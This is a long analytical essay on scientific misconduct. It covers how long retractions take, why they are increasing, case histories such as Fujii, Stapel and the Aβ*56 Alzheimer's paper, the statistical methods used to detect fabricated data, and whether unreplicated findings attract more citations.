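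Data on retraction times end too soon to include flawed papers that may be caught later, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. In a medical trial, researchers can correct for it because they know how many patients are still alive when the trial stops. Nobody knows how many flawed papers remain uncaught. Joëts and Mignon used statistical models designed for this problem, but their sample contained only retracted papers, so the models could not account for uncaught ones. PubPeer's 10-month figure has the same weakness, since it leaves out papers that have drawn serious criticism but have not yet been retracted.

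### Have journals become faster?

Steen and colleagues reported in 2013 that retracted papers published up to 2002 had taken an average of 49.82 months to be retracted, compared with 23.82 months for those published later. Some of this difference may come from the team having collected its data in May 2012, when newer papers had had less time to be retracted. A paper from 1985 had had 27 years, while one from 2010 had had about two. No paper in the later group could show a delay of more than nine years and four months.

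By a rough calculation, this cut-off alone could explain about 16 of the 26 months by which the average fell. The calculation assumes that journals never changed speed, that every flawed paper had a 25% chance of retraction each year, and that such papers appeared at a steady rate. A search in May 2012 would then give averages of about 40 months for the earlier group and 24 for the later one, which matches the later group's actual average. With the 10% chance from the earlier example, the averages would be 87 and 32 months, a fall of 55 months even though journals had not changed speed.

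That leaves perhaps ten months for a genuine improvement. When Steen and colleagues grouped the same data by retraction date, the average delay rose from 29.60 months for retractions up to 2002 to 33.81 months for those from 2003 onwards. This comparison has the opposite bias, because the oldest paper in the data dates from 1973, which limited how long the delays for early retractions could be. Steen and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract that later retractions could raise the average for recent papers.

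Other studies have the same problem. *Retractions in cancer research* gives an average delay of almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for 1995–2004 and 2.3 years for 2005–2014. The last group had been in print for about ten years at most, so it could not include longer delays. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports an overall median delay of two years and concludes that delays had greatly shortened. A decade later, Venturini and colleagues found a delay of about two years for recent papers and drew the same conclusion, but recent papers will tend to show short delays whenever a study is done.

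The older papers in Venturini and colleagues' data are evidence of a real change. The median delay for retracted papers published in 1992 was about 21 years, which censoring cannot explain. With a steady 10% chance of retraction each year, half of the 1992 papers retracted by 2025 would have been retracted within about 6.3 years. The longer delay suggests that the chance of retraction was very low in the 1990s and rose later, for old papers as well as new ones. Few papers from 1992 have been retracted, so one prolific fraudster could shift the median, but the cancer data show a similar pattern.

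Journals have therefore probably become more willing to retract papers, but that doesn't mean a flawed paper published today will be retracted within two years. A fairer test would give each year's papers the same amount of time, for example by counting how many of every 100,000 are retracted within three years of publication.

### How many are never caught?

Venturini and colleagues matched retractions to more than 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021. They calculated the retraction incidence, the share of each year's papers that journals have since retracted. It doubled about every 5.6 years (margin of error 5.1 to 6.0), reaching about 0.12%, or one paper in 830, for 2021. Some recent papers that will be retracted have not been yet, so censoring makes this growth look smaller and cannot be its cause.

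The 0.12% will increase as journals retract more papers from 2021. Steen and colleagues estimated that journals issue 68% of eventual retractions within three years and 83% within five. On that schedule, the figure would reach about 0.15%. However, their estimate assumes that journals retract every flawed paper within 200 months, so it accounts for slow retractions but not for flawed papers that are never caught.

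Anonymous surveys suggest that many fraudulent papers have not been retracted. Bradford cites two analyses of pooled surveys, which estimated the share of researchers, rather than papers, involved in misconduct at 1.97% in 2009 and 2.9% in 2021. The increase may reflect differences in the surveys and in what they counted. Researchers may also be reluctant to confess, even anonymously. Steen and colleagues describe a survey of 2,000 psychologists in which 1.7% admitted falsifying data, while the estimated true share was 9%.

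A share of researchers can't be compared directly with a share of papers. If 100 researchers each sign 20 papers in a career, with five names on every paper, they produce 400 papers in all. If two of them each fake one paper, 0.5% of the papers are fraudulent. The share rises to 5% if those two fake half of their papers, and falls to 0.1%, close to the retraction rate, if everyone signs 100 papers and the two fake only one each. The surveys of researchers therefore suggest, but don't prove, that most fraud escapes detection.

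In a survey of 125 corresponding authors from major medical journals, five (4%) reported discovering fraudulent data in their own article after publication. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and those who replied may not have been typical. Even 1% would be roughly eight times the current retraction rate. Carlisle found false data in a large share of the trials submitted to one anaesthesia journal, which also suggests that retractions capture only a small part of the problem, although those were manuscripts, not published papers.

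If most papers that deserve retraction are never retracted, the usual two-year figure describes an unrepresentative minority. Suppose 1% of papers deserve retraction and journals eventually retract 0.15%. Then 85% of the bad papers would remain in the literature indefinitely. The median time to retraction for the whole group would be undefined, because fewer than half would ever be retracted.

### Why retractions are increasing

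More retractions could mean that researchers are publishing more bad papers, that journals are removing a larger share of them, or both. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued for the second. He found that retractions had grown by about 20% a year since 1980, while the share of papers with published corrections had barely moved. He reasoned that corrections should have risen too if researchers had been getting sloppier.

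He also found that many more journals had begun to retract papers, but that retractions at each of those journals had risen by less than 1% a year. In the United States, allegations to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in federally funded health research, nearly doubled between 1994 and 2011, but findings of guilt did not increase. The figures from the office are the weakest evidence, since it can process only a limited number of cases.

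Journals also began to retract for new reasons. In Steen and colleagues' data, the first paper retracted for plagiarism dates from 1979, and the first for duplicate publication from 1990. In his interview with Bradford, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, compares the change to cancer screening, where a disease seems rare until doctors start testing for it.

Fanelli's argument is persuasive for the years it covers, but he wrote before the mass retractions of paper-mill articles. The steady rate of corrections he described would not reveal that kind of fraud, because someone who buys a fabricated paper has little reason to send the journal a correction. The pattern of many journals each retracting a few papers has also changed. Venturini and colleagues found that two or three publishers accounted for half of the retracted papers from 2021. Fewer than ten countries accounted for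 90% of them, down from about 15 in 1992, even though research had spread to more countries.

Organised fraud would produce this concentration, but so would a few publishers searching harder. At least some of the growth must reflect more misconduct, because paper mills produce articles that would not otherwise exist. How much is unknown, and Venturini and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish more misconduct from more detection. Researchers could learn more by applying the same checks to random samples of papers from different years.

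A falling retraction rate is just as ambiguous. Venturini and colleagues found that the rate has recently been flat or declining in the United States, and that it fell in Germany over the three decades. They suggest that stronger screening or editorial policies may explain the American trend, but it could equally be that fewer people are checking papers.

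## Why can fabricated data go unnoticed for years?

Steen and colleagues found that fraudulent papers take the longest to retract, but an average delay doesn't show who knew what before the retraction. Inquiry reports, retraction notices and critics' analyses do show this for a few famous cases, which differ greatly. Some of the papers fooled almost everyone, but in one case leading specialists had stopped relying on the results ten years before any journal acted.

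### Yoshitaka Fujii: twelve years of open suspicion

Fujii was a Japanese anaesthetist who published trials of drugs, especially granisetron, against nausea and vomiting after surgery. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists eventually concluded that he had faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011 (Dyer, 2012, *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*).

The first published doubt about Fujii's data came early, in April 2000, when Kranke, Apfel and colleagues pointed out in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting* that the number of patients with headaches barely varied across 21 of his trials. They called the data "incredibly nice" but did not accuse him of fraud. The journal printed an unconvincing reply from Fujii and closed the matter.

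Tramèr (2013) reports in *The Fujii story* that in 2001 Kranke's group showed that Fujii's trials, by then about two-thirds of all granisetron trials, found a larger benefit than anyone else's. He adds that an editorial in the same issue suggested that differences between the patients might explain the gap. Tramèr was a journal editor and had sat on the expert panels he criticises. Apfel also wrote to the American and Japanese drug regulators and to the Japanese society, and told Retraction Watch that he got either no reply or a cursory one.

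In 2002 an international panel met to write treatment guidelines and left out all of Fujii's work, almost 70 trials with more than 7,200 patients. The panel gave no reason, and nobody asked for one. When it updated the guidelines three years later, it omitted a newer drug, ramosetron, because only Fujii had tested it. Meanwhile the main anaesthesia journals, one after another, stopped publishing him. Fujii turned to journals of surgery, gynaecology and ophthalmology, whose editors probably hadn't heard the rumours about him.

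Specialists had therefore stopped relying on Fujii long before the retractions, while outsiders kept relying on him. A 2006 review for Cochrane, a respected series of medical evidence reviews, cited 69 of his papers. Its lead author, John Carlisle, later did more than anyone to expose him. As late as 2012, another review included 14 of Fujii's trials, partly because no journal had retracted them. In *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting* (Carlisle, 2012), granisetron appeared to cut the risk of nausea by 51% with Fujii's trials included and by 36% without them. The drug therefore works, but less well than the pooled evidence had suggested.

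The inquiries that led to the retractions began in 2011, after Fujii sent a paper to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*. Its editors wrote to his department at Toho University, which found that the study had no ethical approval and could not establish that it had taken place. In 2012 Carlisle published a statistical analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, and 23 editors jointly asked his past and present institutions to check 192 papers. The institutions vouched for nine, and journals retracted the other 183. Some of the retracted papers may describe real work. The University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that Fujii had carried out some experiments, but he supplied too little data to show whether he had done them as described.

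Tramèr thinks the 2000 letter already contained strong evidence of fabrication. If that is right, the detection lag for Fujii's earliest fakes was about seven years, and the correction lag was another twelve or thirteen. If the decisive evidence came only in 2012, nearly all of the delay was in detection. The earlier date seems better for specialists, who behaved as though the question was settled, but a surgeon reading one of the later papers had no such warning.

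### Diederik Stapel: doubts that stayed private

No one publicly doubted the work of Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, until September 2011. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports a final count of 55 fraudulent publications, plus 11 older ones with signs of fraud, the earliest from 1996. The inquiry could establish definite fabrication only as far back as 2004. It could not check the data from his early years in Amsterdam, which had been destroyed in line with the guidelines in the Dutch code of conduct for research.

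The committee's interim report, Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars's *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011), describes Stapel's method. He usually worked with one junior colleague at a time. Together they developed a theory, designed an experiment, and prepared the questionnaires and the sweets for rewarding participants. The colleague often drew up a table of the results they expected. Stapel then took the materials away in his car, supposedly to a school where he had contacts. A few weeks later he handed over a dataset that confirmed nearly every prediction.

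No school had taken part. When colleagues asked to see the completed questionnaires, Stapel said that neither he nor the schools had room to keep them. When they asked which school was involved, he gave vague answers and forbade them to contact it.

Decisive evidence against Stapel emerged less than two months after doubts about his work became public. Three young researchers in his department reported him in late August 2011, after months of gathering details. The rector appointed a committee on 9 September, Stapel supplied a list of his falsified journal articles, and the committee published its interim findings on 31 October. The first retraction followed in December, and by 2015 journals had retracted 58 of his publications.

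The long delay came before that, and part of it does not appear in any published record. The interim report found that three other young researchers had raised the alarm earlier and that two professors had noticed data that were too good to be true. Nobody followed up any of these warnings.

### A protein in Alzheimer's disease

In March 2006 *Nature* published a paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They reported a previously unknown form of the protein amyloid beta, which they named Aβ\*56, and found that young rats injected with it forgot what they had learned. Many researchers already believed that clumps of amyloid cause Alzheimer's disease, and the paper seemed to identify a specific form that was responsible. By 2022 about 2,300 articles had cited it, according to *Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), an investigation for *Science*.

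An early sign of trouble came in 2008, when Dennis Selkoe, a Harvard neurologist and a leading supporter of the amyloid theory, reported in two papers that he could not find Aβ\*56 in human tissues or fluids. Several other laboratories also failed to find it, but few published the result. Journals had little interest in negative findings, and researchers did not want to contradict a famous colleague. The protein is also unstable, so a laboratory could fail to find it even if it existed.

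The doubts about the images arose almost by accident. In August 2021 a lawyer hired Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, to examine research on an experimental Alzheimer's drug. The lawyer's clients were betting that the drug company's shares would fall. While searching PubPeer for similar cases, Schrag found comments on other papers by Lesné, which led him to the *Nature* paper. He reported his concerns to *Nature* early in 2022, and *Science* published them that July, 16 years after the paper appeared.

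The retraction took another two years. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) lists signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and states that the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Ashe agreed to the retraction, but Lesné did not. The university had cleared Lesné of misconduct over this paper. It later told journals of "data integrity concerns" in four of his papers, and he resigned in 2025 (*University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns*, Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025).

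Ashe maintains that the protein, Aβ\*56, exists. In a reply on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, she wrote that her laboratory regularly detects it in some of its mice. The manipulated images make the 2006 paper unsound, but they can't show that the protein doesn't exist.

The related papers took even longer to correct. Piller had reported in 2022 that an image from the *Nature* paper reappeared in another paper five years later. *Neurobiology of Aging* did not retract a 2011 paper for reusing a figure in this way until March 2026, according to Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026). *Retraction notice to "Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers"* (Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2026) cites the duplicated figure as grounds for doubting the whole paper. Readers could have compared the two figures at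 any time since 2011.

### Signing at the top

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments and presented a field study of more than 13,000 car insurance customers. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which would have raised their premiums.

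The paper's authors raised the first public doubt in 2020, when they and two colleagues published a series of failed replications, including a large one that closely followed one of the laboratory experiments. They also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before anybody signed anything. They attributed the difference to a failure of random assignment and posted the data online.

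That posting led to the exposure in August 2021, when the blog Data Colada, run by three behavioural scientists who check research in their field, published evidence from the spreadsheet that somebody had invented the mileages. *PNAS* retracted the paper the next month. Ariely, who had supplied the insurance data, denied inventing them. The whole process took nine years, but the exposure and retraction took about 18 months once outsiders could download the file.

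In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments, which Gino had been responsible for. If both accusations are right, the paper on honesty contained two unconnected sets of false data. Harvard's inquiry concluded that Gino had committed misconduct in this and other studies, and in May 2025 the university revoked her tenure and dismissed her. Gino denies falsifying data and sued Harvard and the bloggers.

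### Two frauds that fell apart quickly

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, became famous around 2000 for reporting that he had turned organic materials into superconductors and tiny transistors. In 2001 he published a new paper about every eight days. Laboratories around the world tried to copy his devices and failed, but at first many blamed their own technique.

In spring 2002 physicists at Princeton and Cornell noticed that Jan Hendrik Schön's graphs of supposedly different devices contained identical random noise. Bell Labs, his employer, appointed an outside committee, which asked for the original data. Schön had kept no proper notebooks, had deleted the files, and could produce no working device. In September the committee upheld 16 of the 24 allegations of misconduct. *Science* retracted eight papers within weeks, and *Nature* retracted seven in March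 2003.

The second case came to light within days. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study linking the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death among 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. The figures came from Surgisphere, a little-known American company that claimed to hold the hospitals' records. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

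More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter on 28 May that listed problems with the study and asked for the data. Journalists found that the paper reported more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded at the time. The co-authors from outside Surgisphere commissioned an independent audit, but the company refused to hand over the full dataset. These co-authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. A second Surgisphere paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted the same day. Nobody outside the company has shown that the database existed in the form described.

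| Case | Published | First public doubt | Decisive evidence | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii | From 1993 | April 2000 | 2000 or 2012 | 2012–13 |
| Stapel | From 1996 or 2004 | September 2011 | October 2011 | From December 2011 |
| Amyloid paper | March 2006 | 2008 (protein), 2022 (images) | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Signing at the top | 2012 | 2020 | August 2021 | September 2021 |
| Schön's organic transistor | October 2001 | May 2002 | September 2002 | March 2003 |
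| Surgisphere in *The Lancet* | 22 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 | Early June 2020 | 4 June 2020 |

The table doesn't show when readers stopped relying on the work in each case because none of the cases has a clear date for this. Specialists stopped relying on Fujii's papers early, as described above, but other readers stopped at different times or not at all.

Schön's rivals needed his devices to work, so they lost money with every failure and had a reason to study his graphs closely. Few people had such a reason to test Fujii's work. His papers recommended 3 mg of granisetron, but doctors in the United States kept using 1 mg, so Apfel thought the papers had probably not affected patients there.

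Researchers can cite a paper as background without relying on its result or testing it. This may help explain why the problems in the amyloid paper went unnoticed for so long, even though it was cited 2,300 times and the stakes were enormous. Selkoe and Cummings argue in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers* that the *Science* investigation overstated the paper's influence and that current drug development does not depend on it. Both men are invested in the amyloid theory, and the experts Piller interviewed thought the damage was serious. But if Selkoe and Cummings are even partly right, fewer researchers depended on the result than the citation count suggests, so fewer had reason to test it.

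High stakes weren't enough to expose Wakefield quickly either, because the evidence of what he had done lay in confidential medical records. Access to the data, or an open refusal to provide it, seems to have mattered at least as much as the stakes. One or the other set off the last stage of the Schön, Surgisphere and signing cases, and Fujii's exposure began when a university asked him for his records. Six famous cases can't prove a rule, though, and everything moved faster during the pandemic.

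### How investigators find invented numbers

People are bad at imitating chance, and Kranke and colleagues used this to check Fujii's headache figures. Suppose one patient in ten gets a headache and each trial group has 30 patients. Groups will average three headaches, but about one group in nine should have either none or at least six. If group after group has two, three or four, somebody probably made up or copied the numbers.

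Carlisle applied the same idea to the patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, such as age and weight. Random assignment makes the groups similar, but rarely almost identical. If two groups each have 50 patients whose weights typically vary by 10 kg, the gap between the two average weights will usually be around 2 kg, and it will be under 0.1 kg in only about 4% of trials. One such match is no cause for suspicion, but ten independent matches in a row would happen by chance only about once in 100 trillion attempts.

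For each characteristic, Carlisle calculated the probability that chance would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one reported. In properly randomised trials, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Retraction Watch (2017) explains that his method flags trials with too many values close to 1, where the groups are too alike, or close to 0, where they are too different.

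A trial can be flagged for innocent reasons. Characteristics such as height and weight are correlated, so they aren't independent evidence, and some trials deliberately balance their groups. Authors also make typing errors. Carlisle's original formula gave wrong results when papers rounded their averages heavily, and when he recalculated with simulations, the number of Fujii's trials with odds below one in 100,000 fell from 24 to 12. His overall conclusion still held, because the odds of the whole collection arising by chance remained below one in ten thousand trillion.

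Fujii's results were also too consistent. Across his 28 trials of granisetron for nausea, the drug's measured effect varied no more than it would by chance. In 16 trials by other researchers, chance could explain only about a third of the variation, as one would expect when hospitals and patients differ. Carlisle found the same lack of extra variation in most of his other comparisons of Fujii's trials, across five drugs.

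Another test needs only a pocket calculator. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published it in 2016 under the name GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose a paper reports that 25 people rated a film from 1 to 7, in whole numbers, with an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings can average 3.47.

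The average of 25 people's whole-number answers can have only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, so an invented average has a 75% chance of failing the GRIM test. With 90 people the chance falls to 10%, and with 100 or more the test is useless for averages reported to two decimal places. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in about half of the 71 psychology papers they could test. Many were surely innocent, since a single unanswered question changes the number of people being averaged. GRIM also can't catch anyone who, like Stapel, invents a whole dataset and then calculates the averages correctly.

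Detecting fabricated images takes a different approach. Biologists often separate proteins by size in a gel, where each protein shows up as a dark band. Copying a band can make a protein seem present or more plentiful. Piller describes how Schrag tested two bands that looked suspiciously alike. He matched their contrast, coloured one red and the other green, lined them up and laid one over the other, so that identical areas turned yellow. He then calculated how closely they matched, point by point, on a scale where identical images score 1. The pair scored 0.98. Natural bands also resemble each other, but far less closely. Schrag acknowledged that image processing can create false matches, and he called his findings red flags because proving misconduct would require the original, unpublished images.

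Computer files can also preserve traces of editing. Real mileages cluster around a typical value, with fewer far above or below it. In the insurance spreadsheet, however, as many customers had driven 40,000 to 50,000 miles as had driven 10,000 to 20,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Customers' earlier odometer readings were often round thousands, as handwritten estimates are, but the later ones were not. Half of the earlier readings were in one typeface and half in another, and most of those in the second looked like copies of readings in the first with up to 1,000 miles added.

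Data Colada looked inside the Excel file from Gino's experiment. Excel keeps a hidden list of the order in which it calculates a sheet's formulas, and this list can reveal where a row used to be. Several participants appeared out of sequence in the spreadsheet, and the hidden list suggested that somebody had moved rows from one experimental group to the other. Those rows strongly favoured the hypothesis.

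In December 2026, modern type in images of supposedly mid-twentieth-century documents exposed another paper. Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that the *American Economic Review* retracted the paper, a 2019 study of a work programme in postwar Italy.

### Why reviewers and co-authors miss it

Most of these checks were possible from the day of publication, and some need no special skill. Reviewers rarely make them because they start from trust. In an extract from Piller's book on the Alzheimer's cases, published by The Transmitter, a researcher says he can't recall ever starting a review by distrusting the authors. Trust is usually sensible, since most authors are honest and reviewers have limited time. But it leaves reviewers judging whether a result is plausible, so they can miss fabricated data that a competent fraudster has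 made look plausible.

Stapel read widely and based his invented results on what colleagues already expected, according to Scientific American's *Strategies to address questionable statistical practices*. Colleagues took his improbable success rate as proof of his skill, though it should have worried anyone who knew how often experiments fail. The Noort committee at Groningen also had the impression that when reviewers asked for more data, Stapel supplied them quickly and in the desired form, in which case peer review helped him improve the fabrication.

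Co-authors are closer to the work, but in many collaborations only one person handles the data. A junior member of Lesné's laboratory told Piller that Lesné prepared all the images for the papers he published with junior staff. Stapel's collaborators analysed his spreadsheets without meeting a participant, and the inquiry found no sign that any of them knew the data were fabricated. Some thought he was doing them a favour by saving them the work of collecting data. One young researcher who kept asking for the raw data ended up in a fierce argument with Stapel, who suggested that the researcher was questioning his competence as a famous professor.

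Co-authors who can see the original data sometimes catch fabrication. In November 2026, *Cell Reports* retracted a biotech company's paper on Parkinson's disease after a co-author discovered that the first author had changed data points. The changes reduced the variation in the data and made the results more statistically significant, according to Retraction Watch's *'Too good to be true'* (2026).

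People disagree about how much blame reviewers deserve. Stapel's 137 publications involved 70 co-authors, many journal reviewers and 18 doctoral committees, and the inquiry's chairs, Levelt, Drenth and Noort, found it remarkable that these people had noticed almost none of the oddities. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg University's newspaper Univers, replied that the investigating committees already knew most of the research was fraudulent, while the reviewers were reading work by a star scientist with a spotless reputation.

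That is a fair defence of a reviewer who saw a single manuscript, but a weaker one of the people around Stapel. At least eight of them noticed something wrong at the time, and the suspicions of five led to nothing. Junior researchers saw the data most closely but also had the most to lose, because Stapel could end their collaboration or question their fitness for a doctoral post.

### What caught frauds reveal about the rest

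Fujii and Stapel each faked dozens of papers, which helped others catch them. Kranke and colleagues needed 21 of Fujii's trials to show that the headache counts were too regular. A researcher who fakes one trial leaves no such pattern. In 2017 Carlisle screened 5,087 trials in eight journals for baseline figures that had less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring. He flagged only eight of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, and seven of those eight were by Fujii. Some of the 72 may have had nothing wrong with their baseline figures, but a screen this strict misses most bad trials.

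The exposed researchers were also careless or unlucky. Somebody left two typefaces in a spreadsheet, and Schön pasted the same noise into several graphs. Data fabricated by generating realistic random numbers on a computer and checking the averages would pass most of the tests described here. The known cases therefore show how detection works, but they are a poor guide to undetected fraud. They probably overrepresent prolific authors, crude methods and results that people cared about.

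Checking every paper in a defined group avoids this problem, and Carlisle's examination of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* comes closest to doing so. *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), an editorial published with that study, gives a worldwide estimate in its title. That estimate extrapolates a long way from one journal's records. The journal's submissions may be unusual, and in most cases Carlisle relied on his own judgement, without a confession or an inquiry, to decide which data were false.

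## Are unreplicable findings cited more, and does a failed replication change that?

The best-known study of the question concluded that researchers cite unsound findings more than sound ones. If that is right, a long detection lag matters more, because the harm an unsound finding does depends on how many people build on it as well as on how long it stands.

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to 80 papers from three of the replication projects described earlier: 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a paper as replicated if the new study found a significant effect in the original direction. By the end of 2019, the 40 papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the 40 that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

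For comparison, the average recent paper around 2016 drew 3 to 6 citations a year in the psychology journals concerned, 6 to 10 in the economics journals, and about 40 in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that cited a failed finding averaged 25.6 citations themselves, compared with 23.7 for papers that cited a replicated one, a difference that could easily be chance.

News of the failed replications did little to change how the findings were cited. After the replication projects published their results, the citation gap between findings that failed to replicate and those that held up narrowed by only about 1.2 citations a year, which was not statistically significant. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also examined about 2,000 later papers that cited the failed findings, and only 12% acknowledged that the result had failed to replicate or that the evidence was mixed.

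### What the figure of 153 means

Papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations in the study than papers that replicated, but many readers took this to mean 153 times as many. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, stated that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less", which is close to the paper's own wording. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reported "over 150 times more often" in its text and "up to 300 times more often" above it. The statistician Andrew Gelman corrected the error in a blog post that borrows the paper's title, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024).

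*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reports that the average paper in the data file Serra-Garcia and Gneezy posted had 438 citations. If that average also holds for the 80 papers, those that failed to replicate had about 515 citations each, roughly 40% more than the others, which had about 362.

### Does the gap appear in other samples?

A 40% gap would still be important, but this sample is too small to establish it securely. A few papers have thousands of citations while most have far fewer, and the standard deviation in the posted data is about 710, well above the average. By a rough calculation, randomly splitting papers like these into two groups of 40 would produce a gap of 153 citations or more about one time in three.

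In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own test, the odds of getting such a result by chance were about one in 1,000. Their test is more precise than the rough calculation because it compares papers within each project, which removes some of the variation. But it uses Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts that assumes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average. Raff points out that the variance here is more than a thousand times the average. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used adjusted margins of error that are meant to account for this, so the problem doesn't invalidate the test. However, the adjusted margins can still be too narrow when the sample is small and a few papers dominate it.

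The choice of psychology papers also matters. Of the psychology project's 100 studies, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only the 41 that had prediction markets. Raff found 139 papers in their file and could not work out how they had arrived at a sample of 80. The file probably holds all 100 psychology papers plus the 39 other papers in the sample.

Raff reran the analysis on the larger set in six ways, and none showed that papers that failed to replicate got more citations. He then built a model that follows citations year by year and lets the link between replication and citations differ by field. He found no link in any of the three original groups. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated drew more citations, though Raff had picked many of the machine learning papers out of personal interest.

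Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that their overall result holds when they include 96 of the psychology papers, but they acknowledge that psychology on its own shows only a small, non-significant gap in citations. The evidence for their claim therefore comes largely from the 39 papers from economics, *Nature* and *Science*, of which only 15 failed to replicate.

Arslan and Eleftheriadou, in *Are studies that replicate cited more?*, looked at 99 of the psychology papers. By 2015, when the project published its results, the papers that failed had about 51 citations each and those that replicated had about 47. Over the next three years, papers in both groups gained about 39 more each. Even researchers whose studies failed to replicate cited those studies as often as researchers whose studies replicated cited theirs. But the margin of error is wide. The 2015 figures are compatible with anything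 from about 20% fewer citations for the failed papers to about 50% more, so they can't rule out a gap of 40%.

In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) report a similar result from a larger collection. They examined replication attempts on 190 studies from eight sources and found that citations did not predict which had succeeded. They also checked 45,144 psychology articles for reporting errors that changed whether a result counted as significant. Articles with such an error averaged 52 citations and those without averaged 47, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for field, year and the number of tests reported.

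Gelman raises a different objection, that one replication can't divide papers into replicable and unreplicable ones. He is right that the labels are crude, but random mislabelling would usually hide a real gap in citations and is unlikely to create a false one.

SCORE's 164 papers would be a better test, since they come from 54 journals and about half of them failed to replicate. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of their citations yet. If their citations are as uneven as those of the psychology papers, such a comparison would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a 40% gap in citations. A high citation count is no sign that a finding will replicate, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that unsound findings attract more citations in general.

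### How a gap could arise without anyone preferring unsound work

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to interesting results. If so, unsound papers could be cited more because they are more interesting, even if nobody who cites them cares whether they are sound.

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers of each of four kinds, and an interesting paper gets 30 citations while a dull one gets 10.

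| Kind of paper | Submitted | Accepted | Citations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting and sound | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Interesting but unsound | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Dull but sound | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Dull and unsound | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The journal accepts 60 unsound papers, which average 26.7 citations each (1,600 in total), and 140 sound papers, which average 22.9 (3,200 in total). Among the submissions, sound and unsound papers were equally likely to be interesting. But a dull, unsound paper has little chance of acceptance, so five out of six accepted unsound papers are interesting, compared with fewer than two-thirds of accepted sound papers.

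The gap in this example is only 17%. With these acceptance rates, it could not exceed 30% even if dull papers got no citations. A gap of 40% would need a harsher trade-off by reviewers or another cause.

One reader who replied to Gelman's post proposed such a cause, which is that surprising results attract attention and are also more likely to be errors or flukes. Suppose that 150 of the 200 interesting submissions are unsound, rather than 100. With the same acceptance rates, unsound papers now average 27.6 citations and sound ones 19.5, a gap of about 42%. If the journal accepted half of each kind, with no leniency towards interesting papers, the averages would be 22.0 and 16.7, still a gap of 32%. A citation gap alone is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are lax.

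Serra-Garcia and Gneezy offer the prediction markets as further support. Experts forecast fairly well which papers would fail to replicate, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Reviewers with similar expertise might therefore have had the same doubts and accepted the papers anyway. But like SCORE's forecasters, these experts were judging in hindsight, so the original reviewers may not have shared their doubts.

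Dougherty and Horne's data fit either explanation. In the psychology project, findings that raters considered more surprising were less likely to replicate, and across the 190 studies, journals with higher impact factors had somewhat lower success rates. The statistical evidence for both patterns was weak.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy state that they cannot test what causes the citation gap. Registered reports might allow a test, because journals accept these papers before anyone has collected the data. Reviewers can't be lenient about an exciting result that doesn't exist yet, so any citation gap caused by such leniency should disappear among these papers.

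### Citations after a failed replication

Papers ought to be cited less after a failed replication, but two studies found little evidence that they are. Both used the psychology project, which was a convenient test because its replications were all published together. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, followed 95 of the papers and found little sign that citations adjusted to the results. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 and estimated that a failed replication reduced a paper's citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

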